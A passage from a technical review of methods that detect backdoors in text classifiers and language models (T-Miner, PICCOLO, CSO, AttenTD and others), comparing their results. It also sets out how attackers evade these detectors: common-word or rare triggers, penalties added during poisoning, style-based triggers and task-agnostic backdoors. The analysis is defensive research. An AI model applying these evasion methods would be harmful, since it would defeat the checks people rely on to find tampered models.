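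With this access, the defender needs no training data, clean inputs or knowledge of the trigger or target class. Because the target class is unknown, the defender has to check every class as a possible target for every other class, which means two directions for a two-class model and twelve for a four-class model. Azizi and colleagues evaluated only the two directions they had attacked in their four-class news models, world news to sports and business to science. Checking all twelve would take longer and create more chances to flag a clean model by mistake.

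T-Miner also assumes that the attacker keeps the trigger to four words at most and achieves an attack success rate above 90%.

### Results on 480 models

Azizi and colleagues trained 240 backdoored and 240 clean classifiers for five tasks. For the backdoored models, they poisoned 10% of the training data and used equal numbers of one-, two-, three- and four-word triggers. These models reached average attack success rates of 97% to 99%.

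| Task | Type of classifier | Backdoored models | Missed, greedy search | Missed, wider search | False alarms, wider search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | LSTM | 40 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Hate speech | LSTM | 40 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Film reviews | LSTM | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| News topics | two-directional LSTM | 80 | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| Fake news | small transformer | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the wider search, T-Miner caught all 240 backdoored models and wrongly flagged 3 of the 240 clean ones, so it classified 477 of 480 models correctly, or 99.4%. The paper's headline accuracy of 98.75% slightly understates this result. It equals 237/240, the share of clean models that T-Miner passed.

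The greedy search missed 25 backdoored models and wrongly flagged 4 clean ones. Those counts give an accuracy of 94.0%, though the paper reports 87.5%. The 19 missed news models all had a backdoor that made them classify world news as sports. The generator produced ordinary sports words for these models, such as "nba" and "stadium", but no trigger words, and the sports words alone were too weak to pass the 60% filter.

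### Phrases that fool clean models

All three false alarms came from restaurant-review models, where T-Miner found universal phrases such as "delicious gem phenomenal" and "delicious wonderful perfect". The word "delicious" appeared in 20% of the positive reviews in the training data, so the classifier learned to associate it strongly with the label, much as it would with a planted trigger. Azizi and colleagues regard such phrases as triggers inherent in the dataset. These phrases resemble the natural Trojans in the TrojAI report, and it is similarly unclear whether flagging them is an error.

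Azizi and colleagues also trained 40 clean spam filters on the Enron email collection, a task on which earlier work had found that even random edits greatly reduce accuracy. T-Miner flagged 16 of the 40. They call this an unexpected benefit because it reveals fragile models. A user may well want to know that a model is fragile, but T-Miner's verdict does not distinguish a fragile model from one that somebody has tampered with. For a user who wants to know about tampering, the false-positive rate is 40%, compared with 1.25% in the main test.

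### Triggers made of common words

Azizi and colleagues also tested attackers who know how T-Miner works. The most successful attack used triggers made from the most common 5% of words in the training data. These words appear in many ordinary texts of both classes, so the classifier associates each one less strongly with the target class, which gives the generator a weaker signal.

The attack required poisoning 25% of the training data instead of 10%, and no single common word worked well enough as a trigger. But with triggers of two to four words, T-Miner missed 25 of 150 backdoored models.

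In 63 of the 125 detections, the generator recovered no trigger words, and T-Miner flagged the model because of a universal phrase. T-Miner therefore found part of the trigger in only 62 of the 150 models. The other 63 detections were probably not just luck, since universal phrases caused false alarms in only 3 of 240 clean models. Such heavy poisoning may change the hidden layer in ways that make other phrases stand out too, though Azizi and colleagues did not test this.

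The T-Miner paper proposes running the most common words directly through the outlier test. On the three tasks where T-Miner had missed backdoored models, this always produced an outlier, and it produced none for 40 clean models. The defender would need to know which words are common in the training data, but could estimate this from similar text. For example, 97% of the most common words in the film-review data were also among the most common in another collection of film reviews.

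Other attacks rarely or never evaded T-Miner. With the wider search, it caught every model when the attacker scattered the trigger's three words through the text or planted ten triggers at once. It also caught all 30 models trained to keep triggers close to ordinary phrases in the hidden layer. The targeted phrases did join the ordinary clusters, but the generator combined the trigger words with other words into new phrases that stood out. When the attacker used weak backdoors with success rates below 60%, T-Miner missed 16 of 150 models, all of them hate-speech classifiers.

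### Fourteen minutes per model

Pre-training T-Miner's generator took an average of 57 minutes on one graphics card, and the defender does this once for each vocabulary. Checking each model then took 14.1 minutes. MNTD, by contrast, takes hours to prepare but then checks each model almost instantly. T-Miner therefore suits a customer with one model much better than a server that has to check the models of many clients.

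### Near chance on larger transformers

Later researchers used T-Miner as a baseline for their own detectors, and it did badly on the large pre-trained transformers that were by then standard. *PICCOLO* tested it on TrojAI models built on BERT, its smaller version DistilBERT, and GPT-2, and reports an AUC of 0.53, barely better than guessing. T-Miner's accuracy ranged from 0.43 to 0.59 across the groups of models.

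Nearly all the errors were missed backdoors. In the largest group, the training set from TrojAI's fifth round, T-Miner caught 105 of 828 backdoored models (13%) and wrongly flagged 26 of 670 clean ones (4%). It took 47 to 56 minutes per model on average, so Liu and colleagues ran it on only 100 randomly chosen models from each architecture's test set.

Lyu and colleagues found that T-Miner did somewhat better but still poorly on BERT sentiment classifiers. Its accuracy was 0.54 on IMDB film reviews, 0.60 on Yelp reviews, 0.64 on Amazon reviews and 0.67 on SST-2, a collection of short film-review sentences. Accuracy stayed between 0.58 and 0.60 across three designs of the small classifier on top of BERT.

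*LMSanitator* (Wei, Meng and colleagues, 2023) cites two papers as having shown that T-Miner's accuracy on large transformers is below 0.6. They are the PICCOLO paper and *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2022). All six PICCOLO authors are among the eight who wrote the second paper, so the results of Lyu and colleagues, who belong to a different group, are better independent confirmation. All of these researchers were presenting rival detectors, which calls for some caution, but the results are too consistent to dismiss.

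### Why it may have failed

Trigger length explains only a small part of T-Miner's failure. Some TrojAI triggers have more than 30 words, far more than the four that T-Miner is designed for, and it caught only 6 of 211 models with phrase triggers in the fifth-round tests. But it also caught only 21 of 99 models with single-word triggers. T-Miner also did poorly in the experiments of Lyu and colleagues, which met its assumptions about the attacker. No trigger in those experiments had more than three words, and attack success was at least 97% on average.

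Tokenisation is a more plausible explanation. The original classifiers mostly read whole words, while BERT splits rarer words into pieces. One TrojAI model had the trigger "immensity", which BERT reads as "im", "men" and "sity". To recover this trigger, the generator would have to produce all three pieces in the right order. Instead, it inserted "minority", "concord" and "robbers". None of these words changed the label of more than 30% of the inputs. Lyu and colleagues also describe T-Miner's tokenisation as too restrictive in practice.

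In the fifth-round tests, T-Miner failed to generate the trigger for 283 (87%) of the 326 models whose triggers contained words split into several pieces. It also missed about 87% of all the backdoored models in those tests, including those with simpler triggers. The two figures are only roughly comparable, because failing to generate a trigger is not quite the same as missing a model. But if split words were the main obstacle, T-Miner should have done clearly better on the other models.

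Tokenisation could also give the generator poor feedback, whatever the trigger is. Random sequences of word pieces contain fragments such as "ango" and "meister" in places where they would never occur in real text. Because a pre-trained transformer has learned from real text, its labels for these sequences may reveal little about how it handles a review. This seems plausible, but none of these papers tested it.

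Lyu and colleagues give another reason, that T-Miner was designed for "time series models", presumably recurrent networks such as LSTMs, and not for transformers. This can't be the whole explanation, because T-Miner caught all 40 backdoored transformers in the original test without a false alarm. But those transformers were tiny, with two attention heads and 32 numbers to represent each word, whereas BERT has twelve layers and uses 768 numbers per token. The test shows that T-Miner can work on a small transformer, but gives little evidence about a large pre-trained one.

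Liu and colleagues blame the generator, arguing that it has to learn the distribution of possible triggers, which is difficult when a trigger could be almost any text. This argument doesn't quite fit T-Miner, which learns from the classifier's responses and never sees example triggers, but their evidence does suggest that the generator is the part that fails. They ranked the words T-Miner generated for 24 backdoored models from TrojAI's sixth round by frequency, and only one model had a trigger word in the top 100. For the "immensity" model, the generator added different words to different inputs, which the diversity loss is supposed to prevent.

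A faulty reimplementation is less likely. Liu and colleagues describe T-Miner without mentioning its outlier test, so they may have run a simplified version. But that test can only clear models that the filter would otherwise flag, so omitting it would tend to cause false alarms rather than missed backdoors. Their T-Miner also reached an accuracy of 0.883 on 103 small recurrent classifiers trained on restaurant reviews.

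The most likely explanation is therefore some combination of model size, pre-training and tokenisation. The small recurrent models and the large transformers differed in all three, so these results cannot separate their effects. Testing T-Miner on transformers of increasing size, with the same triggers and a whole-word vocabulary, would at least show whether size alone is enough to make it fail.

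## PICCOLO: recovering likely trigger words by optimisation

PICCOLO works by trigger inversion. It starts from clean sentences and uses gradients to search for added words that push the suspect model's predictions towards one class. As with MNTD's queries, this is difficult because words, unlike pixels, cannot change gradually. A text classifier gives each token (a word or a piece of one) a number and uses it to look up the token's embedding in a table. The gradient can show how the embedding should change, but not which other row to pick.

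One way around this is to optimise the embedding directly and then find the nearest word. Liu and colleagues show how this can fail, using a TrojAI model whose trigger is "immensity". An optimised embedding moved all 20 test sentences to the target class, but the nearest word, "lankan", moved only a quarter of them. BERT has about 30,000 tokens in a 768-dimensional space, so almost every point the search can reach is far from any real word.

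GBDA, a method for generating adversarial text that Liu and colleagues adapted as a baseline, instead optimises a mixture of tokens, similar to the blend of words that T-Miner's decoder gives the classifier. It keeps a probability for every token at each added position, and the defender then tests the most probable ones. To recover "immensity", GBDA had to find three tokens, "im", "men" and "sity". It found "im", "van" and "duty", which changed the classification of 70% of the sentences, and no combination of the top ten tokens at each position did better. The search treated the positions as independent, so choosing "im" for the first did not make "men" more likely in the second, and all three positions ended up with similar token probabilities.

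### Mixtures of whole words

PICCOLO uses mixtures of whole words. It represents an unknown word as a vector $x$ with one entry for each of about 7,000 common English words, where each entry is the probability that the unknown word is that one. Before the search, PICCOLO builds a matrix $M_{w2t}$ that lists the tokens of every word. The longest word has seven tokens, so every word gets seven slots, and meaningless padding tokens fill the unused ones. A second matrix, $M_{t2e}$, holds the embedding of every token. Multiplication then replaces the table lookup:

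$$e = x\, M_{w2t}\, M_{t2e}.$$

For a known word, $x$ has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, and the product is what the lookup would return, plus some padding. For a mixture, the product is a weighted average. Suppose $x$ gives 0.6 to "immensity" and 0.4 to "way", which is a single token. The last slot then holds 0.6 times the embedding of "sity" plus 0.4 times that of "way", and the two slots before it mix "im" and "men" with padding in the same proportions. Raising the probability of "immensity" strengthens all three of its pieces in their correct slots. With this encoding, the search recovered the trigger.

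Liu and colleagues call the transformed model equivalent to the original, assuming that padding tokens do not affect its behaviour. When they returned to separate tokens, PICCOLO's accuracy on the test models of TrojAI's sixth round fell from 90.7% to 81.9%.

### The search

The optimiser does not adjust $x$ directly. It adjusts a vector $z$ whose entries can take any value, and a smooth function squeezes them into the range from 0 to 1:

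$$x = \frac{\tanh(z) + 1}{2}.$$

PICCOLO's tanh form keeps each probability between 0 and 1 but does not make the probabilities add up to 1. If the total is much larger than 1, the embeddings become abnormally large, and the model's response may be unrelated to how it treats real text. GBDA avoids this by normalising the probabilities at every step, but Liu and colleagues found that this stopped the real trigger words from reaching high probabilities. PICCOLO therefore normalises only once every 30 steps in a 100-step search. On a model with the trigger "supposing knowingly screaming immune fixer stances", the word "immune" stood out with delayed normalisation but not with normalisation at every step. Replacing both the tanh form and the delay with GBDA's method lowered accuracy from 90.7% to 77.6%.

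The search minimises a weighted sum of four terms:

- a cross-entropy loss that rewards moving the sentences to the target class (weight 1);
- a term that favours words with a strong effect on the parts of the model's internal representation that matter most for that class (weight 0.2);
- a penalty on the size of the entries in $x$ that applies only while too many of them exceed 0.5, so that a few words stand out (weight 0.1);
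- a cross-entropy loss that penalises words which also change the predictions of a clean model for the same task (weight 0.5).

The published formula adds the second term to the loss, which would discourage the words the term is supposed to favour, so the plus sign is probably a misprint. The fourth term helps exclude words such as "wonderful" that make any sentiment classifier more positive. Liu and colleagues describe this term as optional because the defender may have no clean model.

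PICCOLO repeats the search for every class because the target class is unknown. It also searches with the unknown word at the start of the sentences and again with it at the end, because some TrojAI triggers work in only one half of a text. It then takes the ten most likely words from each of two optimised vectors, or twenty from each for GPT-2, and inserts them into the clean sentences singly and in pairs. If any word or pair moves more than 90% of the sentences to the target class, PICCOLO flags the model.

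### When only part of the trigger turns up

This check fails on many long triggers. One TrojAI model had the trigger "discern knew regardlessly commentator ceaseless judgements belief". No single word or pair of words from it had a high attack success rate. The three words "discern belief commentator" did, but "commentator" ranked only 330th in the optimised vector. A defender would have to test about 5.9 million sets to cover every set of three from the top 330 words, even ignoring word order.

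Liu and colleagues therefore added a second test, word discriminativity analysis, which measures how much a model's decision depends on whether a given word is present, even if that word alone cannot change the prediction. They reason that a model trained on poisoned data learns something close to a detector for some of the trigger's words.

The test uses the transformer's summary vector for a sentence, which the final classifier turns into class scores. For each candidate word $w$, PICCOLO collects the summary vectors of sentences with and without $w$, then trains a linear classifier to tell them apart. The linear classifier's weights, $\theta_w$, show how the transformer encodes the presence of $w$. In a preliminary experiment, Liu and colleagues inserted each of 500 random words into 2,000 Amazon reviews and left another 2,000 unchanged. A linear classifier on BERT's summary vectors detected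 the word with over 90% accuracy on average.

PICCOLO then measures how much each entry of the summary vector matters for target class $\ell$. It draws random summary vectors $c$ and, for each one, moves entry $i$ through five values covering the range seen in natural sentences while holding the other entries fixed. Let $\delta_{i,c}(k)$ be the score of class $\ell$ minus the score of the class that the model originally assigned to $c$, when entry $i$ has the value $k$. The importance of entry $i$ is

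$$I_\ell[i] = \mathbb{E}_{c}\Big[\max_k \delta_{i,c}(k) - \min_k \delta_{i,c}(k)\Big].$$

For example, if moving an entry from −2 to 2 raises the difference in scores from 0 to 5, its importance for that random vector is 5. The discriminativity of the model for word $w$ is the dot product

$$d_w^{\,\ell} = \sum_i \theta_w[i]\; I_\ell[i],$$

which is large when the entries that signal the word's presence are also the ones that drive the decision. PICCOLO flags the model if this number exceeds 170 for any candidate word. If neither test raises an alarm, it classifies the model as clean.

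For the seven-word trigger, the search ranked "belief" as the most likely word, with a dot product of 193, so PICCOLO flagged the model despite recovering only part of the trigger. For a clean model whose most likely word was "ignite", the largest dot product was 119. Without this test, PICCOLO missed 95 of the 240 backdoored models in the sixth round's test set, while the full version missed 27. False alarms barely changed, with 16 without the test and 18 with it.

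The formula is cruder than the reasoning behind it because it defines importance as a maximum minus a minimum. The result is never negative, so it doesn't show whether raising an entry favours the target class or the original one. A word that lowers an entry therefore reduces the score even if lowering that entry pushes the prediction towards the target class. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that there may be better ways to approximate the model.

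The threshold of 170 is also hard to justify in general. Liu and colleagues chose it empirically and describe it as roughly the largest dot product between any word and any clean classifier, but don't say which clean models they used. *CSO-LLM* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) objects that PICCOLO's many settings are all empirical and that nobody has reported how sensitive the results are to them.

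### What the defender must have

PICCOLO needs white-box access, including gradients and the internal summary vector. It also needs up to 20 clean sentences per class, but not the training data or any triggered input. It works only on classification tasks, which can include labelling each word in a sentence.

Like the other detectors, PICCOLO also needs a finished model. In federated learning, the obvious candidate is the aggregated global model.

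The defender may also need a clean model. The published settings give the optional fourth term a weight of 0.5, so the reported results apparently benefited from a clean model. Li and colleagues point out that a defender who has a clean model for the task could use it instead. That objection is fair for a customer who wants one working classifier, but less so for a marketplace that has to vet other people's models.

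### Results on 3,839 models

Liu and colleagues evaluated PICCOLO on 1,907 clean and 1,932 backdoored models, covering five transformer architectures, two recurrent ones and 17 types of attack. They report an AUC of about 0.9, compared with 0.70 for GBDA and 0.53 for T-Miner.

Most of the models came from rounds 5 to 7 of TrojAI, the first rounds to cover text. The models in rounds 5 and 6 classified the sentiment of reviews. Triggers in round 5 included meaningful phrases and whole sentences, while the phrases in round 6 were strings of random words. In round 7, the models labelled names of people, places and other entities, and a trigger made them mislabel only words of one class as another. The table combines training and test models. The last two columns give AUC on the competition's test sets.

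| Round | Backdoored models caught | Clean models wrongly flagged | PICCOLO's AUC in the competition | Best other team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 942 of 1,082 | 85 of 885 | 0.936 | 0.958 |
| 6 | 234 of 264 | 19 of 264 | 0.943 | 0.919 |
| 7 | 247 of 288 | 9 of 288 | 0.920 | 0.908 |

PICCOLO ranked first in rounds 6 and 7. Other teams mostly trained classifiers on the example models TrojAI supplied. This approach worked well in round 5 because many triggers appeared in both the training and test models. Liu and colleagues also added a trained classifier to their round 5 entry, so its AUC of 0.936 doesn't measure PICCOLO alone. The counts in the table measure PICCOLO alone, but for round 5 they cover only 1,967 of the 2,152 models the paper lists.

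The competition results make it less likely that Liu and colleagues tuned the thresholds to the models they tested. The organisers kept the test models and a separate holdout set on their own servers. On the holdout set, PICCOLO's AUC was 0.918 in round 6 and 0.917 in round 7.

Long, meaningful triggers caused the most failures. In round 5, PICCOLO caught 96% of models with a single-character trigger, 83% with a one-word trigger and 68% with a phrase or sentence. It missed most of the models whose trigger was a 31-word sentence about an "Outside Context Problem". In round 6, it caught 84% of models whose triggers were random phrases. Models with several triggers were easier to detect (93% in round 5) because finding one trigger is enough.

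PICCOLO's search placed at least one real trigger word among the 20 most likely words for 21 of the 24 backdoored training models in round 6, compared with 6 of the 24 for GBDA. For one model, however, the highest-ranked trigger word was 2,550th.

PICCOLO took an average of 279 seconds per model for DistilBERT, 350 for BERT and 513 for GPT-2, about the same as GBDA. It took 34 seconds for small recurrent classifiers. PICCOLO needs no lengthy preparation, so it is practical for a customer with a single model.

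### Attackers who know the method

The easiest way to evade PICCOLO is to choose a trigger that isn't in its word list. Liu and colleagues built 80 backdoored models with triggers from a list of 14,000 words but outside the original 7,000. PICCOLO caught 58% of them with its usual list and 83% with the longer one. For triggers found only in a list of 21,000 words, it caught 53% with the usual list and 87% with the 21,000-word list. They could not test longer lists because their graphics card ran out of memory. An attacker can use rare words, names or invented strings, and the "cf" and "bb" triggers of Kurita and colleagues are probably not in any list of common words. A defender could instead search for single tokens, which needs no word list but is less accurate, as described above.

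Attackers can also train the model to resist the search. Liu and colleagues added a penalty during poisoning that kept the real trigger words at low probabilities in the optimised vector. As the penalty grew, both attack success and detection fell. With phrase triggers, PICCOLO detected all ten models when attack success was 86%, eight when it was 73% and seven when it was 69%. Liu and colleagues regard the weaker attacks as ineffective, but a trigger that works two times out of three might still be useful to a spammer. A similar penalty on the dot product hardly helped the attacker. PICCOLO detected at least nine of ten models in every setting except one, where attack success had fallen to 46%.

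### Triggers without fixed words

Some backdoors respond to the style or grammar of a sentence, so they have no fixed trigger phrase to recover. The Hidden Killer attack rewrites text to fit an unusual sentence structure, so that "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" becomes "when you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure". The Combination Lock attack replaces words with synonyms according to a secret pattern.

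Liu and colleagues nevertheless report accuracies of 90% to 100% on 240 models with and without Hidden Killer backdoors, and 90% to 95% on another 240 for Combination Lock. They attribute this to traces that the rewriting leaves in individual words. In one film-review dataset, "when you" appeared 3 times in the clean training samples and 120 times in the poisoned ones. A model trained on these samples can learn to associate the phrase itself with the target class.

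*CLIBE* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) disputes that this works in practice. It found that PICCOLO could recover effective words for Hidden Killer only with certain clean sentences. By the paper's calculation, a random draw has less than a 5% chance of producing sentences on which the recovered words reach an 80% attack success rate. The defender would already have to know the trigger to choose suitable sentences.

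This is a serious objection, but it doesn't fully explain the conflicting results. The calculation covers only words that change predictions by themselves, and discriminativity analysis can flag a model without finding any such words. However, Liu and colleagues do not report how much their results varied with the choice of sentences. One could largely settle the question by running PICCOLO on the same Hidden Killer models with many random draws of 20 sentences per class and recording which of its two tests flagged the model each time.

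CLIBE, a detector by Zeng and colleagues, searches for a small change to the weights in the model's attention layers rather than for trigger words. It looks for a change that makes the model assign a few reference texts to a suspected target class, then checks whether the same change also moves other texts to that class. In a backdoored model it should, because the change activates the same mechanism as the trigger. Zeng and colleagues report an average AUC above 0.95 on three attacks based on style, syntax or machine-generated text. They also scanned 49 popular models from Hugging Face and found one that probably contained a backdoor.

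### DBS and backdoors planted before the task exists

DBS, the method of Shen, Liu and colleagues, also searches for a probability distribution over words. It converts scores into probabilities with a softmax, whose temperature determines how evenly the probability is spread. Unlike PICCOLO, DBS adjusts the temperature during the search, generally lowering it so that the distribution narrows towards one word. It has no discriminativity test and classifies a model by the lowest loss that the search reaches.

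Wei and colleagues found that both methods struggle with task-agnostic backdoors, where the attacker poisons a pre-trained model before anyone has chosen a task for it. The trigger makes the model produce a particular output vector, and the target class is whichever class the user's classifier later assigns to that vector. In their experiments, PICCOLO's search hardly ever converged when run on these models.

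They offer two explanations. First, plots of PICCOLO's loss show a small basin surrounded by steep peaks for a task-agnostic backdoor and a much gentler surface for an ordinary one. They also argue that PICCOLO's word encoding adds layers that make the model harder to optimise. The second explanation can't account for the difference, because PICCOLO adds the same layers for ordinary backdoors.

The detector LMSanitator searches for the attacker's output vector instead of the trigger. It can optimise embeddings freely because they don't need to match real words. It classified 92.8% of 960 models correctly. Its advantage is limited to attacks that use a predefined output vector, which ordinary backdoors don't have.

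### Tests on generative language models

Reese and colleagues conclude that these traditional detection methods are obsolete and computationally infeasible for large language models, because there are too many possible inputs and new triggers can be as subtle as an abstract concept or the context of a conversation. Research since then has mostly studied an easier case, in which a generative model works as a classifier with a fixed set of one-word answers.

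A major difficulty is that ordinary words can look more like triggers than the real trigger does. Li and colleagues planted the trigger phrase "Tell me seriously" in a small FLAN-T5 model that classified film reviews. They ranked about 30,000 tokens by how strongly each pushed negative reviews towards "positive". The top ten included "Effective" and "infectious", while "seriously" came 830th. Their method, CSO, penalises candidates that move the model's internal representation in the same direction as genuine examples of the target class, which raised "seriously" to second place.

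*Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presented an earlier version of the idea in a small study of ten FLAN-T5 models, five of them backdoored. In its tables of the highest-ranked candidates, the token "seriously" is in the top five for all five backdoored models. The paper shows rankings of three-token phrases for only two of these models, and the full trigger ranked first for one and second for the other. The paper discusses PICCOLO and DBS without testing them, and claims that neither had been shown to find real triggers. This is too harsh on PICCOLO, given its results on the round 6 models, though those results were for single trigger words, not complete phrases.

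The 2026 study tested PICCOLO on FLAN-T5 and Qwen3 models with up to 4 billion parameters. For each model and task, Li and colleagues trained ten clean models, plus ten backdoored ones for each attack setting. Dirty-label poisoning adds the trigger to texts from other classes and changes their labels, while clean-label poisoning adds it only to texts already in the target class. A detection counted only if the detector also identified the right target class.

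The table shows the results for the trigger "Tell me seriously", using the slower version of CSO, which searches real tokens. The recovery figures count correct tokens across all ten models. The trigger has three tokens, so the maximum is 30. A score of 4/30 means the method found four correct tokens, possibly without recovering the complete phrase from any model.

| Model and task | Poisoning | PICCOLO: models caught | PICCOLO: tokens found | CSO: models caught | CSO: tokens found |
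|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, film reviews | clean-label, low rate | 7/10 | 0/30 | 8/10 | 26/30 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, film reviews | clean-label, high rate | 8/10 | 4/30 | 10/10 | 25/30 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, film reviews | dirty-label, low rate | 8/10 | 0/30 | 9/10 | 30/30 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, film reviews | dirty-label, high rate | 9/10 | 2/30 | 10/10 | 30/30 |
| Qwen3-4B, seven question topics | clean-label, high rate | 1/10 | 2/30 | 10/10 | 25/30 |
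| Qwen3-4B, seven question topics | dirty-label, high rate | 0/10 | 1/30 | 9/10 | 30/30 |

At the two low poisoning rates on film reviews, PICCOLO detected 15 of 20 backdoored models without recovering any trigger tokens. It raised no false alarms on the ten clean models, so it was probably not flagging models indiscriminately. Poisoning may have made the backdoored models unusually sensitive to other words, much as T-Miner flagged many models because of phrases unrelated to the trigger. The defender cannot learn from these detections which words to block.

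The second trigger in the study was the rare string "mb". One table gives PICCOLO a recovery score of 0/10 for it, but according to the appendix, "mb" was not in PICCOLO's vocabulary and Li and colleagues did not evaluate its recovery, so the score does not show that the search failed. On film reviews with Qwen3-0.6B, PICCOLO still flagged 39 of the 40 models with this trigger.

Over all eight combinations of model and task, PICCOLO wrongly flagged 8 of 80 clean models, compared with 54 for DBS, 56 for CLIBE and 5 for CSO. Zeng and colleagues designed CLIBE mainly for triggers without fixed words, so this test was outside its main purpose. All the competing methods also had to be adapted to the new models. Li and colleagues describe PICCOLO as optimising embeddings, the approach it was designed to replace, although they report following its published code. That code, PurduePAML's *PICCOLO_backdoor_detection*,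 contains the TrojAI submissions, and the default settings they list for PICCOLO differ from those in its paper. Li and colleagues' own recovery results also need checking, because the scores of CSO and two of its variants on Qwen3-4B are identical for both tasks, which looks like a copying error.

CSO is accurate but slow. On Qwen3-0.6B, the version that recovers triggers took 1,400 minutes per model, compared with 60 for PICCOLO and 8 for DBS. A faster version took 20 minutes but doesn't recover the trigger. Both versions also missed every model with the trigger "fabulous magnificent", because CSO penalises positive words like these. Li and colleagues reply that this attack is easy to notice, since other positive words partly activate the backdoor and an input filter can remove the trigger.

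Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, used PICCOLO on four models that generate text freely, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models gave a fixed hostile reply when an input contained all $k$ trigger strings. PICCOLO proposed inputs likely to activate the backdoor, and Kaneko labelled each by whether the model gave that reply. A second model then learned from these labels to recognise triggered inputs. For one or two strings, the second model needed no more examples than a model trained on perfectly accurate labels. For three to eight strings, it needed roughly three times as many. With ten strings, most runs failed to reach 95% accuracy even with 10,000 examples.

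These results suggest that PICCOLO's search can be useful on much larger models than those in TrojAI's text rounds. But Kaneko knew that every model had a backdoor and gave the search the exact reply to look for. A defender inspecting an unfamiliar model wouldn't know whether it had a backdoor or which reply to look for. PICCOLO tries every class in a classifier, but a generative model has too many possible replies to try them all.

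## AttenTD: looking for attention captured by one token

AttenTD (Attention-based Trojan Detector) begins much like T-Miner and PICCOLO, by looking for words that change a model's predictions. It then checks how each word affects the model's attention. Lyu and colleagues designed it after finding that in backdoored BERT classifiers, the trigger often draws attention away from the rest of the sentence.

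### Attention as a table of weights

A transformer consists of layers, and each layer contains several attention heads. A head updates every token in a text by mixing in information from the text's tokens, and the attention weights are the proportions of that mixture. For a text of $n$ tokens, they form a table $A$ with $n$ rows and $n$ columns:

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right).$$

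Each token has one row in $Q$, its query, and one row in $K$, its key. Both are lists of $d_k$ numbers that the head computes from the token. Multiplying queries by keys gives a score for every pair of tokens. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the scores moderate, and the softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The entry $A_{ij}$ is the weight of token $j$ in the head's output for token $i$.

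In some heads, most tokens take their largest share from the same token. Lyu and colleagues call this an attention focus head. For a given sentence, token $t$ is the focus if

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\Big[\arg\max_{j} A_{ij} = t\Big] > \alpha,$$

that is, if more than a share $\alpha$ of the rows have their largest weight in column $t$. The head counts as a focus head if this happens in more than $\beta$ sentences of a test set.

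Suppose a head produces these weights for a sentence of four tokens:

| | brilliant | acting | throughout | full stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **brilliant** | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| **acting** | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| **throughout** | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| **full stop** | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

Three of the four rows have their largest weight under "brilliant", a share of 0.75, so "brilliant" is the focus if $\alpha$ is 0.6. If the attacker inserts the trigger "entirely" and four of the five rows then have their largest weight under it, its share is 0.8. The focus has moved from "brilliant" to the trigger, a change called focus drifting.

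The type of a focus head depends on which token it focuses on in the clean sentence. A semantic head focuses on a strongly positive or negative word such as "brilliant". A separator head focuses on a comma, a full stop or one of the markers BERT places at the start and end of a text. All other focus heads are non-semantic.

### How often the focus drifts

Lyu and colleagues trained 1,375 BERT sentiment classifiers on four collections of reviews and put a backdoor in about half of the classifiers. The triggers were single characters, single words, or phrases of two or three words. They studied drifting using the real triggers, which a defender would not have. The table gives, for each type of head, the share of backdoored models, then of clean models, in which at least one head of that type drifted.

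| Reviews | Semantic heads | Separator heads | Non-semantic heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 79% / 10% | 86% / 1% | 81% / 18% |
| SST-2 | 74% / 16% | 80% / 1% | 81% / 28% |
| Yelp | 82% / 5% | 93% / 1% | 89% / 12% |
| Amazon | 81% / 8% | 89% / 0% | 91% / 28% |

Separator heads show the clearest contrast between backdoored and clean models, partly because they were counted only if the pattern appeared in more than 36 sentences, compared with more than 5 for the other types. Drifting in non-semantic heads is much weaker evidence of a backdoor, since it also occurred in up to 28% of clean models.

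In drifting separator heads, the trigger received an average attention weight of 0.67 in backdoored IMDB models and 0.00 in clean ones. A backdoored IMDB model had 47 separator heads on average, but only about 14 of them drifted. The proportions were higher for semantic heads (5 of 7) and non-semantic heads (7 of 10). Most of the drifting heads were in the last three of BERT's twelve layers.

A large attention weight doesn't necessarily have a large effect on the prediction, so Lyu and colleagues also computed attribution scores:

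$$\mathrm{Attr}(A) = A \odot \int_{0}^{1} \frac{\partial F(sA)}{\partial A}\, ds.$$

Here $F$ is the model's output and $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The calculation scales a head's weights up from zero to their full values, adds up how strongly the output responds to each weight along the way, and multiplies the total by the weight itself. In the same separator heads, the trigger's average score was 0.14 in backdoored models and 0.00 in clean ones. By this measure, a backdoored model's prediction depends on the attention the trigger receives.

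### Removing the drifting heads

A more direct test is to remove the drifting heads and see whether the backdoor still works. Lyu and colleagues set the attention weights of these heads to zero and blocked the corresponding part of the skip connection, which would otherwise carry information around the heads. They then measured how many triggered inputs the model classified correctly.

Accuracy on triggered inputs rose by 31 percentage points on IMDB, 23 on SST-2, 32 on Yelp and 22 on Amazon. Most of the gain came from removing separator heads, which alone added 15 to 22 points. Removing only the semantic heads added less than 3. This surprised Lyu and colleagues, who had expected semantic heads to matter more in a sentiment task. They suggest separator heads have a larger effect because there are more of them.

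The drifting heads are probably part of how the backdoor works, but they can't be all of it. The attack success rate on IMDB was 96.8%, so the intact models classified about 3% of triggered reviews correctly. A gain of 31 points raises this to about 34%, which means the trigger still works on roughly two reviews in three.

Even the 31 points may partly reflect general damage. According to the published counts, pruning removed up to 26 of a model's 96 heads, and a two-class model so damaged that it guessed at random would still classify half of the triggered reviews correctly. Lyu and colleagues don't report the effect of removing the same number of other heads or the pruned models' accuracy on clean reviews, both of which would have been useful comparisons.

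### Searching for a word that captures attention

A defender doesn't know the trigger, so AttenTD first has to find candidates. It uses 80 clean IMDB sentences, 40 positive and 40 negative, and a list of 5,486 words with neutral sentiment. The procedure has three steps:

1. Insert each word on its own into the clean sentences, and keep the words that flip the predicted label of 90% of them.
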